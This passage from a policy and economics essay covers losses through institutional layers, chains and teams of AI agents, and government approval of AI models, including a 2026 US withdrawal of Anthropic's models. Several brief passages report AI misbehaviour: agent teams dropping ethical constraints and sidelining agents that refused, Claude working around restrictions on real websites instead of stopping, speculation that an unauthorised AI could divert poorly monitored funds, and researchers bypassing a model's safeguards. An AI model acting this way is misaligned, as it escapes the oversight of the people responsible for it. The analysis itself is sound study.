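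The state had simultaneously started paying people in their own villages through local bank staff and using cards to prove who was collecting the money. Payments became faster for everyone in the villages that switched, including people who had no card yet, but losses fell only among people with cards. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that paying through local bank staff reduced the delay and the identity checks reduced the fraud. An AI that only made an office faster might therefore not reduce fraud.

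Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the smartcards saved $38.5 million a year in the jobs programme, more than nine times what they cost. Yet after two years only about half of all payments used the new system, although senior officials had wanted all of them to. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* adds that Andhra Pradesh had better administrators than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project, so other states may find it harder.

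### Waste and useful overhead

Administration accounted for 34.2% of US health spending in 2017, about twice Canada's 17%, according to *Health Care Administrative Costs in the United States and Canada, 2017* (Himmelstein, Campbell and Woolhandler, 2020). The paper used government reports, accounts that providers file with regulators, surveys of doctors and census data on jobs. US administrative spending totalled $812 billion (Common Dreams, 2020). In 1999 the shares were 31% in the US and 16.7% in Canada, so the US share grew over nearly two decades in which office computers improved enormously.

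Some of the 34.2% must be necessary, since any health system has to keep records, pay its staff and check bills for fraud. HCA-MN's *Health Care Administrative Costs in the United States and Canada, 2017*, a post on an advocacy site, nevertheless calls all of it waste. Even the gap between the two countries is only a rough guide to waste. Brookings' *The Costs of Health Care Administration in the United States and Canada* (2003), a critique of earlier work by the same researchers, describes their method as subtracting Canada's costs from America's. Some of the extra spending may pay for things that Canadians don't get, such as a choice between insurers, and subtraction can't show whether those things are worth the price. Two of the researchers have long campaigned for single-payer insurance, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) notes, though that doesn't make their figures wrong.

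The Indonesian road projects show that cutting administration can increase other losses. A typical grant for village projects was about $8,800, so an audit added nearly four percentage points to the share spent on administration, but it reduced the share that went missing by more than eight points. Without the audits, the government would report lower administrative costs but get less road for the same money.

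### Tainter's diminishing returns to complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter applied a related idea to whole civilisations in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and armies that everyone else has to support. People adopt the best solutions first, so each addition tends to bring less benefit than the last, until many people give up more to support the extra complexity than they gain from it. By then the society has little in reserve for an invasion or a run of bad harvests, and some of its members may be better off if it breaks up. His best-known example is the western Roman Empire, whose early conquests paid for themselves but which later had to tax its farmers heavily just to defend the territory it already had.

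Tainter's theory is about how much each additional official contributes, so it would apply even in a society where nobody stole and every order arrived intact. The layer formula covers only the losses that occur as resources and orders pass through existing officials.

The main weakness of Tainter's theory is that nobody has a good independent measure of a society's complexity or its benefits. Historians can therefore use the theory to explain almost any collapse afterwards, but they can't use it to tell how close a living society is to one. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had much the same institutions as the western half, yet lasted almost a thousand years longer. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection by archaeologists and historians, also argues that many societies that supposedly collapsed reorganised and carried on. Tainter thought that a new source of energy could make complexity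 sustainable again. Cheap AI labour might do the same for administration, or it might just lead to more of it.

### An AI that spends through human institutions

An AI that had to work through human institutions would lose some of its resources the way governments do. If six layers of institutions each passed on 90% of the money they received, the AI's owner would have to spend about $188 million to get a $100 million factory. Spending more can make up for this loss, but not for a mandatory delay.

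Losses would still slow a company that kept reinvesting. If its factories earned enough each year to build an equal number of new ones, the company would double every year without losses. If only 53% of the earnings reached the building sites, it would grow by 53% a year and take about 20 months to double instead of 12, which is still extremely fast.

The owner would also have a strong reason to remove layers. Companies have so many partly because one manager can instruct only a few people properly. With ten people to a manager, instructions for 10,000 workers pass through four layers, and if each layer passes on 90% of what it receives, about 66% of the content survives. If an AI could instruct a hundred people as carefully as a manager instructs ten, two layers would be enough and 81% would survive. If it could talk to every worker directly, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine with workers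 wearing cameras and microphones, 90% would survive. The remaining loss would come from workers who misunderstood the AI or disagreed with it.

Governments could use AI to reduce these losses. The gain could be large in a case like Uganda's, where schools would have received nearly eight times as much if every grant had arrived. But an institution can make this gain only once. One that delivers 53% today could deliver 1.9 times as much by eliminating its losses, and any further growth would have to come from somewhere else. The AI would also need reliable evidence of what had arrived, which in Indonesia meant digging up roads, and it would have to overcome opposition from officials who profited from the losses.

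Institutions that lose track of money might help an AI that acts without authorisation. Where officials can divert most of a school grant for years without parents noticing, an AI might be able to divert some of it too. Better monitoring would recover money and make it harder for an AI to do this.

### Losses inside organisations made of AI agents

An AI could avoid many human layers by giving work to copies of itself, but AI agents also have to pass information and instructions to one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the layer formula to chains of AI agents and calculates that if each agent loses 3% of the intent it receives, a chain of five loses 14.1% of the original intent and a chain of ten loses 26.3%. The 3% is an assumption, and experiments have found both much smaller and much larger losses.

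Capable models pass on plain facts very well. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had AI models relay briefings of twelve facts each, with every model seeing only the previous message. After six handovers, a strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format Zeng tried, while a small, weak one kept 61% to 82%. Bartlett's human chains did much worse, although his stories and drawings were harder to copy than a list of facts. Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway along the weak model's chain, it was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of cases.

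Agents lose more when each one has to do part of the work. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divided maths problems into four stages, each of which saw only what the previous stage had written. One small model solved 15% of the problems this way, 55.5% when every stage could also read the original problem, and 79.5% when it did the whole problem at once. Reading the original recovered over 60% of the loss, which supports Marris and Mueller's view that organisations can correct errors. In a three-stage version, the loss came largely from an instruction to list the quantities in the problem. Asking for the relationships between them as well reduced the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7. The study tested only small models with publicly available weights, so the best current systems may lose less.

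*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that losses shrink as models improve. The researchers gave two copies of a model half the information each about a puzzle that one copy could usually solve with all of it. Among 11 models, the weakest lost about half their success rate, and better models lost steadily less. Pairs that failed often invented facts or didn't ask each other for missing ones. Bigger groups can do much worse. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), two agents lost 15% to 49% of a single agent's performance, and fifty agents lost 80% to 100% of it on the harder tasks.

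A single agent that can see everything avoids these losses. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that a network of agents can't beat an ideal central decision-maker unless the network gets new information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) similarly concludes that a chain of agents only weakens a message unless some step adds evidence, for example by running a test. A team is therefore most useful when its members can gather information separately or when the job is too big for one agent.

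Results from real tasks fit this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the one before. Agents amplified errors 17.2 times when they worked without checking one another, but only 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. An organisation of AI agents would therefore have some reason to keep a layer of supervision.

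It is unclear how many layers of hierarchy a group of AI agents should have. *OrgAgent* (2026) found that company-style hierarchies generally beat other structures, and that on one reading test a hierarchy used about three-quarters less text than a flat group, a large reduction in administration. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found that agents left to organise themselves beat designed hierarchies by 14%. These results may be compatible, because the self-organised agents also formed structures and took on specialised roles.

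Diluted orders may be harder to fix than lost information. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical guidelines. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on the guidelines. Agents that each worked on a narrow part of the problem tended to lose track of constraints that applied to the whole. In some consulting tasks, a few agents refused to take part, and the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal anyway.

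*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how this loss happens in a team of AI agents made up of one manager and eight programmers. The team had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Its instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models. More capable agents are better at passing on facts, but so far they haven't reliably kept every part of an order intact.

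Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The agents in the team all had the same goals and ran on the same model, but they kept to their own assignments and often ignored problems that a single agent would have fixed. Group chats and ordinary reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any agent's work.

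## Whether approvals survive pressure to move fast

Governments sometimes suspend approval steps when delay would do serious harm. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany relied on Russian gas and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by sea. That May, parliament passed a law that let officials skip environmental impact assessments for certain floating terminals. Builders finished the jetty at Wilhelmshaven in 194 days, and the terminal opened in December.

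Part of that speed came from using an existing ship as the terminal, so Germany mainly had to build a jetty and a pipeline. An emergency law would have helped much less if the project had needed a new ship. Politicians were also trying to prevent a winter without enough gas, which voters could easily picture. Most of the gains people expect from AI are new wealth, and governments rarely declare an emergency to make a country richer.

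### Lawful ways around an approval step

A government can also relax its rules in one place. China made Shenzhen a special economic zone in 1980, with easier terms for foreign investors, and opened fourteen more coastal cities in 1984 after seeing the early results. Shulman expects havens for robot factories to spread in much the same way.

But a host country can abolish a zone. Investors used a 2013 law to set up Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island. Próspera wrote many of its own regulations and attracted companies offering experimental gene therapies. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's owners responded to the repeal with a claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion. Anyone planning a huge factory in a zone would have to consider the risk of losing its legal protections.

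A company can instead move the activity to a country that already permits it. Zipline, a Californian drone company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016. US regulators didn't let it make deliveries beyond the sight of any human observer until 2023. Operating in Rwanda gave Zipline seven years of experience, but Americans still had to wait. Moving abroad works well for research and for goods a company can ship, but badly for services that customers need where they live.

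Some data centre developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that plan to do this. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put existing on-site gas generation at data centres worldwide at 2 gigawatts in March, compared with about 114 gigawatts planned, mostly in the United States. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, expects on-site power to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new US data centre demand from 2026 to 2030. That would be an important share of the capacity added, about 36%, but most of the current plans would still be unbuilt in 2030.

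One reason is that the developers face physical delays instead. Good (2026) reports that buyers wait several years for large gas turbines, which has helped suppliers of smaller, modular generators win business. On-site plants also need their own permits. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre from 2024 without air permits, arguing that temporary machines were exempt. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, after neighbours had protested for months about pollution.

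Location seems to matter too. Cleanview later counted 59 projects and found that five states, most of them Republican, had 83% of the proposed on-site capacity. Developers may have chosen those states for their quick permits, but cheap gas and open land would also attract them.

### Hammond on slow governments

All these routes need a government's consent. The economist Samuel Hammond expects approvals to matter less even where nobody repeals them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that the form institutions take depends on how hard it is to find information, strike bargains and enforce rules, and that AI would change this drastically. Governments that adapted slowly would break up or shrink to a few core functions, and private organisations would take over the rest.

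In Hammond's scenario for the early 2030s, life-saving drugs are stuck at the Food and Drug Administration while patients turn to grey markets and to state laws that let them bypass approval. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so companies take their disputes to private arbitrators. Agencies receive more than they can process and enforce only a small fraction of their rules. He thinks some countries would reform in time, but that judicial review, the Senate filibuster and union protests would hold up reform in the United States.

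Competition creates much of the pressure to skip approvals, even when everyone involved would prefer to keep them. Suppose two companies will earn $10 billion each if both wait for a safety review. If only one skips the review, it takes in $16 billion and its rival gets $4 billion, but skipping also brings an expected $3 billion in accident costs. Skipping then earns a company $13 billion instead of $10 billion if its rival waits, and $7 billion instead of $4 billion if its rival also skips. Since each company does better by skipping whatever its rival does, both skip and earn $7 billion each, which is $3 billion less than if both had waited.

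An expected fine of more than $3 billion would make waiting the better choice for both companies. A government that can catch offenders can therefore keep companies from abandoning an approval they would otherwise skip. Competing states have nobody to fine them, so Hammond's argument applies more strongly to them than to companies in one country.

His main historical example is ride-hailing. In New York, he writes, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms. But that commission also licenses the city's ride-hailing drivers, and in 2018 the city froze the number of new ride-hailing vehicles. Uber destroyed the value of the old limit on taxis without ending the need for public permission.

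Laws that let patients bypass drug approval are also weaker evidence than they look that approvals give way under pressure. The United States has had a federal "right to try" law since 2018, but few patients have used it, because manufacturers don't have to supply an unapproved drug and insurers don't have to pay for one. A company that wants to sell to millions of patients still needs approval.

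AI could also strengthen the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns equally about governments that lose authority to private groups with powerful AI and governments that use AI to watch and control everyone. A government that used AI this way could enforce every permit rule it has, but it would have to act on what its AI found. The paper cites a tax department whose fraud-detection system identified fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

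Permissions remain even in Hammond's scenario, where by the 2040s private infrastructure providers decide who may deploy an AI system. A factory owner might then wait for a network operator or an insurer instead of a planning office, and it isn't obvious that the wait would be shorter.

### Rules that held for decades

Many approvals and bans have lasted even though dropping them would bring large gains. Since 1920, the Jones Act has required ships carrying goods between American ports to be built in the United States, where building a ship costs several times as much as it does abroad. Presidents have waived the rule in emergencies, but the 2017 waiver for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria lasted only ten days. The United States has banned the sale of kidneys since 1984, although about 90,000 Americans are waiting for one and thousands die waiting each year.

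Shipbuilders and sailors defend the Jones Act because they would lose a great deal without it, while each customer pays only a little extra. The kidney ban has lasted because many people think it is wrong to buy organs from the poor, and a bigger economic gain might not change their minds. Highly capable AI would face both kinds of objection, from workers who would lose their jobs and from people who think a human should decide certain things.

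Airlines are an example of what can happen when one place escapes a rule and others can see the results. From 1938, a federal board controlled the fares and routes of airlines that flew between states. It had no power over flights within a single state, and from 1949 Pacific Southwest Airlines flew within California for roughly half the fare of comparable interstate routes. Congress ended the federal controls in 1978. The example of cheaper flights in California probably helped to end them, as Shulman's argument predicts, but this took 29 years.

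These cases don't show that rules would survive gains as large as those Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind. Cheaper shipping would add very little to American income, whereas a country that refused robot factories might fall far behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. The immigration rules that Yudkowsky cites have held despite enormous potential gains, but refusing immigrants doesn't leave a country open to attack. Nobody has seen a peacetime rule tested against a gain that was both enormous and military, so we can't tell from history how long approvals would last.

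### The June 2026 withdrawal

Governments can also add an approval step quickly. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the examination period as up to thirty days. The order expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing.

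Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

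The order covered only foreigners, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut everyone out of both models because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same software flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stops more harmless requests.

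On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. DW reports that Lutnick tied the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. The company also promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

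OpenAI then accepted a similar restriction without an order. At the government's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad release about twelve days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had just happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as an advance approval process that companies can't really refuse. The two organisations have very different politics, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

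Writing about the June order, Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop compulsory approval unless an existing or new law authorized it. The administration got much the same effect without a new law by using its existing power over exports against one company, while the other cooperated. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the framework was still unpublished. This adds another kind of friction, because developers can't plan around rules they haven't seen.

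Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law. OpenAI said government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default.

Rivalry with China didn't prevent any of this, although RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. This is evidence that competition between states doesn't always weaken approvals. But the delays lasted less than three weeks, perhaps partly because of pressure from customers and competitors, and a rule that delayed the industry by a year would be a much harder test.

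The withdrawal was easy to enforce because both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework leaves out such open models. It quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models.

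Blocking a release also doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each one-point gain on the paper's scale of AI ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate for recent systems is 9%, and rising. The paper adds that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if the threshold were passed. Limits on deployment would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips, but most of the research could continue inside the company. The June order did affect internal work to some extent, since it covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

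### Where the law still needs a person

An AI that works for an owner can use the owner's legal standing. A factory owner, for example, signs the lease, holds the bank account and pays for any damage, while the AI does the work. The law becomes an obstacle when nobody wants to take on this legal responsibility, or when the AI is acting without anyone's permission.

No US state treats an AI as a legal person, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. An AI therefore can't own a company or a building in its own name. The main requirements in late 2026 are these:

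| Step | What the law requires | What a hired person or firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | US law lets software agree to a contract if its actions are attributable to a person or company | Little help needed, once there is a company |
| Running a company | Delaware corporations need human directors; British companies need at least one, with a verified identity | Serve as director, with a director's legal duties |
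| Opening a company's bank account | US banks must identify at least one person who controls the company | Open the account only if that person really has control |
| Certifying a building's design | A licensed engineer must do or supervise the work | Sign after proper supervision |
| Paying for harm | A person or company is liable | Accept the risk for a fee, or insure against it |

Courts have been unwilling to let companies shift blame to their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The European Union has adopted rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, that make producers liable for defective software as they are for other defective products.

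The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under existing law, someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has no members. Even if it worked, the company would still have to meet a bank's requirements.

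Hired people can handle many routine steps, as agents already do when they set up companies, receive their mail and provide directors. Hiring helps less where a signature puts the signer at risk. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in future earnings if she lost her licence, and signing an AI's design unread carries a 1% chance of that. She should want at least $20,000 to sign. If a proper check costs $5,000 and cuts the risk to 0.1%, she can do the job for $7,000, which covers the check and $2,000 for the remaining risk. Checking is cheaper than signing unread, so some of the delay remains even when everyone is free to hire whomever they like. As the AI's designs became more reliable, checking would save less, until she read them only because the law required it.

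Identity checks also depend on how well people carry them out. In 2012 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman reported on a test of firms that set up companies for clients around the world. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification. Some countries have tightened their rules since, but in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to it.

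Such checks matter most when an AI acts without authorisation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites. The company says the impact was minimal. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An approval rule slows an AI that behaves this way only if a person or a system enforces it, and Yudkowsky's threshold is the point where the AI can defeat that enforcement.

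### Keeping some delay on purpose

People sometimes want an approval to take time, because errors may be discovered during the wait. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the examiner at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly sent the application back for better evidence. By November 1961 doctors in Germany had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

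Kelsey had been worried about nerve damage, so the delay protected people from a danger she hadn't identified when she began asking questions. But it did so only because other countries had approved the drug and their doctors noticed the harm. If every country had waited without running better tests, they would have learned very little.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that societies have survived with inconsistent values and flawed governments partly because slow thinking and slow institutions left a margin for error. It argues that highly capable AI would remove much of that slowness, so mistakes could do their damage before anyone corrected them. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the margin, and slow institutions can also be slow to correct mistakes.

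The cost of waiting is easier to estimate. Let p be the chance that a new product has a serious hidden flaw, H the harm the flaw would do, q the chance that a delay of d years reveals it, and B the yearly benefit of a sound product. The delay is worth having if

p·q·H > (1 − p)·B·d

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound, but has a 5% chance of a flaw that would kill 20,000 people before anyone noticed. A six-month delay that would reveal the flaw half the time would prevent 500 deaths on average, but almost as many people, about 475, would die waiting for the drug. If AI could find as much in one month, the delay would still prevent 500 deaths, and only about 79 people would die waiting. Better checking therefore strengthens the case for a delay while making the best delay shorter.

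The same trade-off applies to a thirty-day review of a new AI model. If AI made research ten times faster, as Forethought's researchers think it may, thirty days would bring three hundred days of ordinary progress, and delaying the medical advances alone could lead to many deaths. But if reviews ran in parallel, each model would be only thirty days late and progress would not slow permanently, unless reviewers fell behind or each new model depended on what developers learned from releasing the last.

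How much delay is worth keeping also depends on whether people can undo a mistake. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours of an order, so a flaw discovered after release might do limited harm. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers, or an engineered organism that has spread in the wild. A month of careful testing before releases like these could prevent irreversible harm.
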